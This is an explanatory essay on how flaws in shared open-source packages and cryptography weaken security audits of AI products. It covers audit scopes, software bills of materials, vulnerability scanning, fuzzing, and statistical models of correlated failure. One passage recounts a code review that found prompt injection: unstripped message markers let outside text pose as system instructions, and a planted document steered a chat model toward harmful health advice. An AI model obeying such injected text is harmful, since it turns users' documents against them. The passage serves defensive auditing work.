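# Flaws in shared software and cryptography, and what they do to audits of AI systems

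## What an audit concludes and what it takes on trust

Firms that build or sell AI systems hire outside auditors to check their security, and customers and regulators rely on the signed result. An audit normally covers one firm or product, but unrelated firms build on the same open-source packages and cryptography, so one flaw can affect many audited systems at once.

Suppose one firm sells an assistant that books hospital appointments, and another sells a tool that reads contracts for lawyers. Each firm hires its own auditor, and both products pass. Both use the same free software package to open uploaded files, and a mistake in that package lets a specially made file run commands on the server. Anyone who finds the mistake can break into both products. The auditors may have done nothing wrong, depending on exactly what they signed.

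### The parts of an audit conclusion

An audit conclusion is a signed statement of which system the auditor examined (the object), the criteria used, the period covered, and the result. The result comes with a level of assurance, which is how sure the auditor claims to be. People use the word "audit" for several rather different statements.

| | Object | Criteria | Time | Strength of the result |
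|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | One service and the controls around it | Trust services criteria | A single date (Type 1) or a period (Type 2) | Reasonable assurance |
| ISO 27001 certificate | A firm's system for managing information security | The ISO/IEC 27001 standard | Three years, with yearly audits | Conforms or does not |
| Common Criteria certificate | One version of one product, in one configuration | A security target written for that product | Until an expiry date | A grade for the depth of testing |
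| Illinois audit of an AI developer | The developer's compliance with a state law | The law, including the developer's own published framework | Every year from 2028 | "Substantially complied" or not |

SOC 2 reports follow standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and cover firms that provide services to others. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 1)* (2025) is a useful example because it covers the platform on which METR, a nonprofit, tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. In December 2025 the audit firm Insight Assurance signed its opinion that METR had suitably designed the platform's security controls as of August 1 of that year. A control is a safeguard that the audited organization commits to, such as a quarterly review of who has access. The opinion offers "reasonable assurance", which means high confidence short of certainty,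 and Insight Assurance listed human error and the circumvention of controls among the limits.

The opinion also holds only if Amazon Web Services, which rents METR its servers, applied the controls that METR assumed. Insight Assurance did not examine Amazon's services. The report lists two of those controls, guarding the data centres and destroying old equipment, although Amazon also supplies the platform's database, its permission management and much of the rest. METR checks Amazon's controls by reading the company's own SOC 2 report once a year, so one auditor's conclusion depends on another's. Accountants call excluding a supplier's services in this way the carve-out method. According to AICPA's *Comparison of SOC 1®, SOC 2®, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), management may instead choose the inclusive method, which includes the supplier's services in the description of the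 system.

A Type 1 report like METR's covers the design of the controls on one day. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also gives an opinion on whether the controls worked over a period, and the firm has some freedom to choose its length. The service provider Windsor Group AG (2026) vouched for three months, from February 20 to May 20, 2026, on the condition that its suppliers and customers carried out their share of the controls. For IBM's *Report of Independent Service Auditors* (2026), PricewaterhouseCoopers examined a full year of controls on IBM's cloud against criteria from the same family. Neither type of report covers what happens after its date or period. When Insight Assurance signed METR's report, four and a half months after the examination date, METR had already moved its main work from an older tool to one built on Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

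An ISO 27001 certificate concerns how a firm manages information security risks. ISO, the international standards body, describes the standard as a framework for this, with 93 controls that include cryptography. Management decides which part of the firm the certificate covers. Sensiba's *Certificate of Registration* (2026) for the Norwegian company Boost AI covers the processes and infrastructure behind its software, from development to support, in line with a dated list of the controls the company applies. Sensiba warns on the certificate that it in no way implies certification of the company's products, processes or services, so it is not a verdict on the chatbot. The certificate is valid until April 2027. NSF's *ISO/IEC 27001 Information Security Management System* describes the usual certification cycle as three years, with an audit each year.

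Common Criteria certificates do concern products, and they examine them in more depth. Secura's *Common Criteria for Software and Embedded Products* explains that evaluators measure a "target of evaluation", which may be a whole product or part of one, against a "security target", a document setting out that product's security needs. A "protection profile" sets out the security needs of a whole type of product. The grades run from EAL 1 to EAL 7. A separate scale covers vulnerability analysis, which the European Commission (2025) defines as the degree of testing evaluators carried out to see how well the product resists attack.

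An evaluation this deep covers only a narrowly defined product. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, the BSI (2025), certified BlackBerry UEM, a program for managing a company's phones and laptops, at grade EAL 4 with an addition for the handling of flaws. The certificate expires on September 7, 2030, and covers only one version and release in its evaluated configuration. The BSI attached the same limit to a certificate under an earlier edition of the criteria. Under a December 2025 amendment to the European scheme by the European Commission (2025), a change to the product or its environment that may weaken the assurance counts as major and should lead to a new evaluation. A customer may therefore be using an update that the evaluators never saw, years before the certificate expires.

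Audits of AI developers are newer than any of these. Capitol News Illinois (2026) reported in July that Illinois had become the first US state to require one every year; New York's law had called for a single audit, when a developer becomes large enough to be covered. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028. These are firms with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, counting affiliates, that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Neither the developer nor the auditor may hold a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie the fee to the audit's result.

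The Illinois audit assesses whether the developer complies with one section of the Act. That section requires the developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Cybersecurity is one of ten topics the framework must address, and there it means protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from tampering or theft. A flawed package in the software that serves a released model to the public could fall outside these requirements. An auditor might still examine the package while assessing the developer's internal controls, or because the flaw opened a path to unreleased weights, but the Act does not mention shared software or require the auditor to look for flaws in it.

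Research on AI auditing seems to have had much the same gap. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) drew 43 requirements from 74 publications on how to audit whether an AI system keeps working acceptably when conditions change. They then showed the list to 128 practitioners, who supported nearly all of it and raised a 44th requirement missing from the literature, covering external components and supply-chain dependencies. The practitioners rated only the original 43, so the 44th rests on written comments alone, and nobody has yet tried the list in a real audit.

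### Code and cryptography that the firm did not write

When the makers of the contract tool choose a package to open uploaded files, that package becomes a direct dependency of their product. It may need a second package to decompress images, which may need a third, and these are transitive dependencies. A program called a package manager fetches them automatically, so the firm's engineers may never have heard of them. The same package can be a direct dependency of one product and sit four steps down in another, in which case only the first product's team will recognize its name in a public warning. A shared dependency is any component, direct or transitive, that several systems use and that their developers did not write.

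A lot of code arrives this way. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, measured a reference stack of 48 open-source projects that together cover an AI system from collecting data to serving answers. They listed the jobs such a system needs done, like orchestrating training or storing models, and had a language model propose projects for each job, with references. They kept a project only if a primary source, such as an AI lab's engineering blog, confirmed that somebody runs it in production. Then they fixed each project at one released version and traced its dependencies with ordinary package managers.

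The 48 projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, which resolve to 11,508 transitive packages. The projects contain 82.6 million lines of their own code and the packages add 309 million, for a total of about 392 million. For each line in the projects an operator chooses, the packages add nearly four more. A human reviewer reading a thousand lines an hour, which is fast, would need close to 200 working years to read it all. About 51 million of the projects' 82.6 million lines belong to what Cesarano and Monperrus call the cross-cutting substrate, the software for containers, logs and monitoring. All the other layers depend on it, so a flaw there has the widest effect.

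These figures describe a constructed example. A given firm may not run all 48 projects, and Cesarano and Monperrus call the stack representative rather than exhaustive. The researchers asked a language model for candidates, which probably tilted the choice toward well-known projects. In other ways the count is too low. The graph includes only direct dependencies for components written in C and C++, and it leaves out software that a system loads while running, such as graphics drivers. The line count omits outside code that developers had copied into their own projects. The package count also doesn't show how many of the packages have flaws, or how many firms share a given one.

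Two products can also share cryptography without sharing any code. A cryptographic primitive is a mathematical building block, such as a signature scheme, a cipher or a hash function (which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint). An implementation is the code or circuitry that carries out the mathematics. It is usually packaged as a library, which a product calls when it needs to sign or encrypt something.

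Suppose the appointment assistant and the contract tool check their software updates with the same signature scheme but use libraries from different makers. A programming error in one library endangers only the product that uses it. An engineer who leaves one firm's signing key in a public folder endangers only that firm, however good its library is. But if a mathematician finds a way to forge signatures in the scheme itself, both products are open to forged updates, and everything else that relies on the scheme is at risk too.

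Ordinary security audits hardly touch this lowest level. METR's controls on access include encrypting stored data and using secure protocols over public networks, but none specifies a cipher or a library. An auditor working from such a list can check that the firm encrypts its data, but takes the strength of the cipher on trust. This division of labour is sensible, because few people can judge a cipher and they seldom work as auditors, but it means that a great many audits rely on the same few pieces of mathematics.

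### Four ways a shared flaw defeats a conclusion

From here on, a flaw "defeats" an audit conclusion when readers can no longer rely on the conclusion for the purpose they had in mind. Flaws in shared dependencies do this in four ways.

In a *scope gap*, the auditor never examined the shared component. The appointment firm's auditor reviews the firm's own code and its staff's access rights, but the file-opening package is outside the scope that the firm and the auditor agreed at the start. The audit report may still be accurate, but the hospital that bought the assistant thought it covered more than it did.

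A *missed flaw* is one that the auditor failed to find in a component they examined. For example, a laboratory might spend three weeks attacking the file-opening package but never try the one kind of malformed file that breaks it. The laboratory may still have followed its standard fully, since reasonable assurance doesn't guarantee that every flaw will be found.

A *later change* means that the component, or what people know about it, changed after the audit. For example, an auditor signs a conclusion in March that is correct at the time, but in May the package's maintainers publish a version with a new mistake, which both products install overnight.

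*Compromised evidence* differs from the other three because the auditor's own tools or proofs relied on the flawed component. The contract firm's auditor accepts a year of access logs because their signatures verify, but the signing library turns out to accept forged signatures. The logs may well be genuine and the conclusion correct, but the signatures are no longer a reason to believe either.

These cases are not always easy to tell apart. Suppose a flaw sits in a package for ten years before anyone notices it. If an auditor examined the package with methods that could have exposed the flaw, "missed flaw" is the better name. If finding it took mathematics that did not exist at the time, the state of knowledge changed after the audit. One flaw can also defeat the conclusions of two audits in different ways. In the opening example, the appointment firm's auditor may have left the package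 out, while the contract firm's auditor tested it and found nothing. Better testing might then fix the contract firm's audit, but repeating the appointment firm's audit with the same scope would produce another clean report.

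## How auditors check shared components

An auditor whose scope includes shared components starts by listing them and, if time allows, ends by reading their code. The checks in between sort the urgent flaws from the irrelevant ones. To follow these steps through, suppose that the contract tool depends on five invented packages:

| Package | Version | What it does | Required by |
|---|---|---|---|
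| fileopen | 2.3 | Opens uploaded files | The contract tool |
| imageread | 1.8 | Decodes the images in those files | fileopen |
| quickzip | 0.9 | Decompresses data | imageread |
| webserve | 5.1 | Handles web requests | The contract tool |
| modelload | 3.0 | Loads the language model from disk | The contract tool |

### Listing the components

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software, with their versions. A generator program compiles it from files the developers already keep, and its contents depend heavily on which file the generator reads. A project file lists the direct dependencies and the versions the developers will accept, such as "fileopen 2.0 or later". A lock file records the exact version of everything the package manager installed, including transitive dependencies. The auditor would find three of the contract tool's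 five components in its project file and all five in its lock file.

Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025), in *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, tried both kinds of file on Gym, an OpenAI library for training AI by trial and error. Gym's project file lists 15 packages, but two popular generators picked up only the five that had an exact version number. After the researchers produced a lock file, both generators listed the same 32 packages. The researchers then ran the generators on lock files from a collection of 2,414 open-source projects and found no mistakes. However, they treated the lock files as the correct answer, so this test could not detect packages that may be missing from the lock files themselves.

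A lock file doesn't list the compiled code inside packages. Maintainers of Python packages often copy in a library written in another language so that the package runs on any machine. Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications*, looked for such copies in the top 100,000 packages on PyPI, the main Python registry. They found copies in 1,878 packages, which affect 28% of the registry through transitive dependencies. The researchers then traced ten known flaws in the copied libraries. The latest versions of 39 packages contained a vulnerable copy, and the code of another 312 could reach one. The affected packages have more than 47 million downloads a month, and maintainers have fixed 54 of the issues the researchers reported.

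If imageread contained an old image library of this kind, the auditor's list would omit it. An SBOM would also miss code that a developer had pasted into the firm's own source, which is how one unsafe snippet spread among AI inference servers. It would list a cryptographic library but not the ciphers the product uses, so auditors need a separate inventory of ciphers.

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) extends a software bill of materials to include models and the datasets used to train them. It includes these because poisoned or unrepresentative training data can create weaknesses that an analysis of software dependencies would never detect, as *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) points out. An AIBOM can hold a reference to each dataset, cryptographically tied to the model, instead of the data itself, which suits firms that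 can't publish their training data.

Most public models don't come with enough information to fill in an AI bill of materials. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated bills for all 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing AI models. The bills scored an average of 54 out of 100 for completeness. All of them had the fields that the format requires, but only 39% named a dataset and 17% gave any technical limitations. Nearly every bill had some text in the description field, but only 211 had more than a placeholder there. The same generator produced all the bills and always left some fields, such as intended use, empty, so it may be responsible for some of the missing information. Either way, the contract tool's auditor may well learn which model the firm uses but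 nothing about its training data.

### Matching versions to known flaws

A scanner then looks up each name and version in databases of published vulnerabilities, many of which have a public identifier called a CVE. The scanner reports three matches for the contract tool, in fileopen, quickzip and webserve. A match means someone has published a flaw in that version of the package, but the contract tool may never use the flawed part. An auditor can conclude even less from the lack of a match. Imageread contains an old image library with a well-known flaw, but the scanner reports no match for imageread because that library isn't on the list. Scanners are shared software too, and in 2026 a compromised one helped attackers reach LiteLLM, a gateway to AI models.

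Most matches may be false alarms. Zhou and colleagues checked the alerts for 16 projects by hand, four in each of four programming languages. Two scanners reported 113 vulnerabilities, and the researchers could confirm nine, so 92% of the alerts were false. One Ruby project triggered ten alerts because it used a large general-purpose library. Almost all concerned web attacks, and the project never loaded the affected modules.

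Version numbers can also mislead, because Linux distributions often fix flaws in an old version of a library without moving to a new one. Alexopoulos and colleagues give the example of OpenSSL 1.1.0l, a widely used cryptographic library. The Debian distribution's copy of that version includes fixes for 25 CVEs. A scanner that reads only the version number would report flaws that Debian has already fixed.

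*An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined the public code of 52 open-source language models for dependencies with known flaws. The researchers started with 72 models that a survey had found in 395 research papers, looked for each model's code on GitHub, and added seven well-known models, such as Qwen, that this search had missed. The code used 482 different packages, in which a database run by the security company Snyk listed 890 vulnerabilities. Of the 33 models with a file declaring their dependencies, 25 (75.8%) allowed at least one version with a known flaw.

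The 75.8% reflects what the files permit more than what anyone runs. If a file accepted a range of versions, the researchers counted it as vulnerable when any version in the range had a flaw, though a fresh installation would normally fetch the newest one. They also did not test whether the models' code could reach the flaws. Exact version numbers were not much safer than ranges, since about 20% of them pointed to a vulnerable version, while 28.5% of ranges included one. Few maintainers seem to have been watching for vulnerabilities, as only nine of the 52 projects had ever merged a change that dealt with one.

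Flaws can stay unknown for years, which is the study's more troubling finding for auditors. Liu and colleagues found a median of 56.2 months between the release of the first affected version and public disclosure, compared with 39 months in an earlier study of Python packages in general. A firm with that median flaw could check its versions against the databases every year and get four, perhaps five, clean results before the flaw was disclosed. Three packages (TensorFlow, Django and Ansible) account for 632 of the 890 vulnerabilities, so the median mostly describes them and may not hold for a typical package.

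A component can also have a clean record because nobody has looked for flaws in it. In a review of 25 popular AI projects, Korczynski and Korczynski, of the security firm Ada Logics, found 12 with no CVE in the previous two years. They searched those 12 for signs of earlier security work and found none. Modelload, which has no match either, could also be unexamined.

### Testing whether the flawed code can run

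The auditor next needs to find out which of the three alerts matter. Reachability analysis builds a call graph, a map of which function calls which, and looks for a path from the product's starting points to the flawed function. Zhou and colleagues checked whether their 16 projects used the flawed functions at all, which reduced the alerts from 113 to 42 and kept all nine real ones. This check is hard to automate because most vulnerability databases don't name the affected functions in a form a program can read. The database for the language Go does, so the researchers automated the check for 12 Go projects and reduced their alerts from 121 to 31.

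In the contract tool, the flaw in webserve is in a function for an old protocol that the tool never uses, so the auditor sets that alert aside. Every upload passes through the flawed code in fileopen, so that flaw clearly matters. The analysis also marks quickzip's flawed function as unreachable, but this is a mistake, because imageread picks a decompression function from a table while it is running, and the call graph leaves out calls of that kind.

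Mistakes like this can be very common. In *When Static Reachability Says No* (October 2026), Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski built call graphs of two Python programs with the analysis tool Joern, then ran the programs to see which functions were used. In asciinema, which records terminal sessions, the call graph had no path to 123 of the 134 functions, yet 113 of those 123 ran. The project's own test script alone ran 86 of them. In Sublist3r, which searches for a website's subdomains, 19 of 24 supposedly unreachable functions ran. One missing call cuts off everything below it, so adding four missing calls to asciinema's graph would have made 50 of the 113 functions reachable. A separate scanner had raised five security warnings in the supposedly unreachable code, all in functions that ran.

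Those error rates are surely not typical, because the researchers picked the two programs for an existing mismatch: Joern's graph differed from one that other researchers had drawn by hand. They also examined the programs' own functions rather than packages. But the path to any package starts in the program's own functions, so the same gaps can hide a flaw in a dependency. Auditors should therefore run the product as well. The contract tool's auditor uploads some test files, records which functions run, and finds quickzip's flawed function among them.

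Even code that runs may be safe in a particular product. *SCARVA* (2026) covers the next step, deciding whether an attacker could exploit a flaw, and gives an example from the database MongoDB. MongoDB includes a vulnerable version of Brotli, a compression library, and a call graph shows a path to it, but the default configuration never selects Brotli. No call graph contains that fact, so someone who knows the product has to supply it.

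### Supplier statements and build records

Often the supplier judges whether a known flaw affects its product. If it does not, the supplier can declare this and explain why in a standard format called the Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX). Zhou and colleagues stress that VEX is only a format. It does not verify the claim, and the hard work moves from the customer to the supplier. AI may eventually do some of that work. *SCARVA* mentions VEX-Bench, a set of 75 expert-labelled cases that tests whether language-model agents can judge if a flaw in a package is exploitable in the software that uses it.

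Suppose the maintainers of imageread declare that the quickzip flaw doesn't affect them, because only very large images trigger it and imageread rejects those. This is correct for anyone who keeps the default settings. But the contract firm raised the size limit last year so that lawyers could upload scans of whole contracts. An auditor who compares the maintainers' reason with the firm's configuration, rather than relying on the statement alone, will notice this and put quickzip back on the list, next to fileopen.

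So far the auditor has assumed that the packages on the server match their labels. Build provenance is a signed record of which source code and which build process produced a package. To check it, the auditor computes a fingerprint of the installed file, compares it with the fingerprint in the record, and verifies the signature. This reveals whether an attacker replaced the package between the build and the server. It doesn't show that the source code is free of flaws, so quickzip passes despite the flaw in its source. Fileopen, imageread and webserve pass too, but modelload has no record, so the auditor can't tell whether the file on the server came from modelload's public code.

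AI projects seem to make little use of such checks. Korczynski and Korczynski found no project among their 25 that verified a signature, a checksum (a simple fingerprint of a file) or a provenance record. Two of the projects fetched outside data for training or model input without validating it, so whoever controlled the server could have altered that data.

Investigators can sometimes work out a component's origin without a record. When packaging tools copy a compiled library into a Python package, they rewrite its labels but don't change the executable code. Alexopoulos and colleagues therefore fingerprint only the code and look up the fingerprint in a database of old Linux packages. If there is no match, they assume that the maintainer built the library from its original source, and they read the version from the library itself. They could establish the exact origin in 73.4% of cases,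 and in 94.9% of those where the library had at least one CVE. This method would probably identify the old image library inside imageread, but it can't show whether someone tampered with modelload's own code.

### Reviewing the component's own code

All the checks so far are for known flaws or signs of tampering. Finding new flaws requires a code review, in which people read the code, run analysis tools on it, and often fuzz it, which means feeding it huge numbers of malformed inputs to see whether any make it fail.

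The review by Korczynski and Korczynski gives an idea of what a small amount of auditing can find. It began in late 2024, with funding from Alpha-Omega and support from the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), two organisations that work on open-source security. The team chose 25 projects for their popularity, GitHub activity and importance to AI development. The projects included training tools, chat applications and agents, among them Hugging Face Transformers, Ollama and AutoGPT. The reviewers did not coordinate with the maintainers beforehand. They looked at how each project handled security, then spent four hours reading its code.

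In those 100 hours, the reviewers found ten vulnerabilities specific to AI. One application inserted a stranger's text into a list of messages and passed the list to the model as a single string. It did not remove the markers that separate messages, so an attacker could write text that closed its own message and opened a new one with the authority of the system's instructions. In another application, users chatted with a model about documents they had uploaded. The reviewers planted a document that made the model give harmful health recommendations, and they could not trace the problem to any line of code. They found it by asking who supplies the files, and they would probably have missed it if they had only read the code line by line.

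Fuzzing was even more productive. The reviewers added it to one project and connected the project to OSS-Fuzz, a service that runs such tests continuously. The tests have since found nearly 50 bugs, at least ten of them relevant to security. The projects generally had poor security practices. Nineteen ran no security analysis tools, 16 had no policy for reporting vulnerabilities, and none consistently reviewed every code change. Twenty had dependencies with known vulnerabilities, including five with at least 100 each, although in a few projects most of these were in example code that users were unlikely to deploy.

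Korczynski and Korczynski reported the flaws privately to each project, but published neither a count of fixes nor a breakdown of findings by project. A firm that uses one of the 25 projects can't tell from their account whether its component had a flaw or whether anyone repaired it.

The contract tool's auditor has time to examine one package in depth and picks imageread, because it handles files from strangers and contains compiled code. After a night of fuzzing, imageread crashes inside the old image library that was missing from the SBOM. The auditor now has three flaws to report, in fileopen, quickzip and the image library.

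### Saying what nobody examined

That leaves modelload, which has no known flaws, no build record and no review. Requirement MR-8.4, which Owotogbe and colleagues added in October 2026 to their list for AI robustness audits, covers this situation. The auditor should identify the outside models, data, software, services and infrastructure that the system depends on, assess how their failure or change could affect the system's behaviour, and state how limited access to them restricts the conclusion. SBOMs and AIBOMs can help identify these dependencies.

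The same requirement applies to the contract tool, although its audit covers security rather than robustness. The auditor would write that the tool relies on modelload 3.0 to load its language model, that a malicious version could read every contract on the server, and that, without a build record or a code review, the audit's conclusion does not extend to modelload. These disclosures don't make modelload safer, but a law firm reading the report can see what the audit doesn't cover and can ask for a review or keep its most sensitive contracts off the system.

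MR-8.4 has thin support so far. Owotogbe and colleagues added it after the practitioners had rated the other requirements, based on comments from just two of them. One of the two raised "third-party and supply chain risks" and auditors' restricted access to outside components. When the researchers went back to their 74 publications, they found some that supported the requirement. Their search had accepted only studies that mentioned practitioners, developers or similar groups together with interviews or surveys, and they acknowledge that this may have excluded relevant work. Technical research on supply chains seems especially likely to have been missed.

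### One shared review or many separate ones

Suppose a hundred firms use fileopen, and each firm's auditor can spend four hours on it, the same time Ada Logics spent reading each project. That makes 400 hours, much of which would go to each auditor separately learning how the package works. A single team with 100 hours would cost a quarter as much and still have 25 times as long as any one of those auditors. It could build a proper fuzzing setup that would keep finding bugs after the team left. The maintainers would also receive one thorough report instead of a hundred overlapping ones. Getting someone to pay is difficult because every firm benefits whether or not it contributes, though outside funding solved that problem for the 25 AI projects.

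A shared review can't replace the whole audit, however, because it covers only one version of the package and doesn't cover how each firm has configured it. A team reviewing imageread would not have learned that the contract firm had raised the size limit. Each firm's auditor would still have to check the installed version, the configuration and the build record, but could rely on the shared team's review of the code. Makers of certified chips already reuse evaluation results in a similar way.

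The more serious objection is that everyone would then depend on one team. If that team overlooks a flaw in fileopen, a hundred audit reports repeat the mistake, and each may look like independent confirmation of the others. Separate reviews would be far safer if auditors missed flaws independently. If each four-hour review had an 80% chance of missing a given flaw, the chance that all 100 auditors missed it would be 0.8<sup>100</sup>, or about one in five billion.

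That number is not credible, because auditors with four hours each will tend to look in the same obvious places with the same tools, and they will all miss a flaw that is somewhere else. Zhou and colleagues found something similar with two scanners, which produced almost identical alerts even though they used different databases. A second auditor using the other scanner would have learned almost nothing new. For the few packages that nearly everyone uses, it is probably better to pay two teams with deliberately different methods, such as one that fuzzes the code and one that starts from how an attacker would approach the product. This would still cost much less than a hundred short reviews. How much the second team adds depends on how often people who work separately make the same mistakes.

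## Why separate systems fail together: the 27-program experiment and the common-cause model

People who work separately make the same mistakes far more often than they would by chance. Engineers learned this when they tried to make software for aircraft and nuclear reactors more reliable by having several teams write the same program. In this method, called N-version programming, a computer runs all the versions on the same input and takes the majority's answer. If each of three versions fails on one input in a thousand, and the failures are independent, meaning that one version's failure on an input doesn't change the chance that another fails on it, then the majority fails on only about three inputs in a million.

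### The 27-program experiment

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested statistically whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to the same specification for an imaginary anti-missile system. The program reads up to 100 radar points, checks 15 mostly geometric conditions, such as whether some of the points fit inside a circle of a given size, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students could consult any book but could not discuss the project with each other.

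Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson drew a different 200 for each program, because using the same set might have filtered out the shared mistakes they were looking for. Then they ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared every output with that of a reference program, which had already been through several million tests.

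Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. The worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. If programs with these failure rates failed independently, two or more would fail together on about 126 inputs. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255, about ten times as many. Eight programs failed at once on two of the inputs.

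One of the Virginia programs failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them too, so a shared classroom doesn't explain the overlap. Experience didn't prevent it either, since the most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as others.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. In exact arithmetic this makes no difference, but the programs compared numbers to limited precision, so they got borderline cases wrong. More than one student also forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is 0. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed on every input where the second did. About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two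 or more programs.

This was one small problem, and the longest program had 1,004 lines. Most of the students had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing it. The original conclusion was only that N-version programming may still help, but less than independence predicts.

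### Some inputs are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already worked out why this should happen. Imagine a large population of programmers who might write the program. For each input *x*, let θ(*x*) be the share of them whose programs would fail on it. If two programmers drawn at random work entirely separately, the chance that both their programs fail on *x* is θ(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs gives

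P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If the programs failed independently, only the first term would remain. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, which is almost never true. So even programs that share no code, and whose programmers never met, will fail together more often than if their failures were independent.

The effect can be large. Suppose every program handles 99% of inputs correctly, and a tenth of programs fail on each of the other inputs. A program then fails on one input in a thousand on average. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in a million. The actual rate is 1% × 10% × 10%, or one in ten thousand, which is a hundred times higher.

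Eckhardt and Lee worked through a case in which a single program fails on two inputs in 10,000 and the system must fail on fewer than one in a billion. If versions failed independently, five would be enough. With the spread of difficulty they assumed across inputs, it takes 17. They also showed that extra versions can do harm, because if more than half of programmers would fail on an input, adding versions makes the majority vote more likely to be wrong. They had no data on how difficulty varies, so their distributions were guesses.

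Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the variance in the formula becomes a covariance, which measures how far inputs that are hard under one method are also hard under the other. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when inputs that are hard under one method tend to be easy under the other, and joint failures are then rarer than they would be under independence. Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, found the same theoretical possibility when generalising a model of redundant hardware.

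Programmers probably have to work in substantially different ways to keep their programs from failing together. In a follow-up study of the faults that cause these shared failures, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how programmers work would do little to reduce them. Two teams that review the same package would likewise need very different methods to avoid missing the same flaws.

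### The experiment repeated with AI

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They gave the original specification to five agent systems, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which ran 23 models between them, and asked for the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests, and 27 of those 48 never failed on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, while about 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently.

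Most of the failures came from one geometry problem. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of the programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can hold them if they form a long, flat triangle. Programs in all three languages and from several agent systems made this mistake. Ron and colleagues examined 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs had failures, and in 81 pairs both failed on exactly the same inputs.

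Majority voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a vote among three. However, one program caused 10,469 of the roughly 18,600 failures, and without it the average for single programs drops to about 173. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, because voting can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs make. So the experiment is good evidence that voting protects against an unusually bad program, but weaker evidence that it protects against a shared misunderstanding.

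Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, with 224 contest-style problems, twelve models and five programming languages. On the average problem, 65.9% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance. This share rose to 71.8% for edge cases, such as the largest input the problem allows. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, the vote achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Using a different programming language helped a little, but changing the prompt, even to request an unconventional solution, made hardly any difference.

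The exact percentages may not apply to newer models, since several of the twelve were small or already old. Nogueira and colleagues also kept only problems of middling difficulty, because very easy and very hard ones are of little use for measuring how failures overlap. Overlap weakens the vote whatever its cause, but part of it may be Eckhardt and Lee's effect rather than a weakness the models share, because the estimate of chance overlap treats all tests of the same kind as equally hard.

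### The common-cause model

Separately written programs fail together on some inputs, but exact copies of one program fail together on every input that triggers a design fault, because copying a component copies its faults (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001, *Modelling software design diversity*). Two AI products that install the same version of a package share its faults in this way. Reliability engineers handle such cases with a simple model that Karl Fleming published in 1975 for backup safety systems.

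Suppose several systems use a common component. With probability γ (gamma) the component is flawed, and then all the systems are flawed. If the component is sound, each system may still have a flaw of its own, with probability *q*, independently of the rest. The chance *p* that any one system is flawed is therefore

p = γ + (1 − γ)q

The *beta factor* is the part of that chance that comes from the common cause:

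β = γ / p

Suppose ten AI products have all passed an audit, but each still has a 5% chance of a serious flaw, and a package they all use accounts for two of those five percentage points. Then *p* = 0.05 and γ = 0.02, which makes *q* = 0.03 / 0.98, or about 0.031, and β = 0.4. The table compares these products with ten that have the same 5% chance but nothing in common.

| | Nothing in common | A common package |
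|---|---|---|
| A given product is flawed | 5% | 5% |
| Expected number of flawed products | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| At least one is flawed | 40% | 28% |
| Five or more are flawed | 0.006% | 2% |
| All ten are flawed | about 10<sup>−13</sup> | 2% |

The first two rows are identical, so an auditor who looks at one product at a time would notice no difference. In the third row, the common package even looks like an improvement, because it concentrates the flaws in fewer, larger events. But in the last row, it turns a practically impossible event into a one-in-fifty risk.

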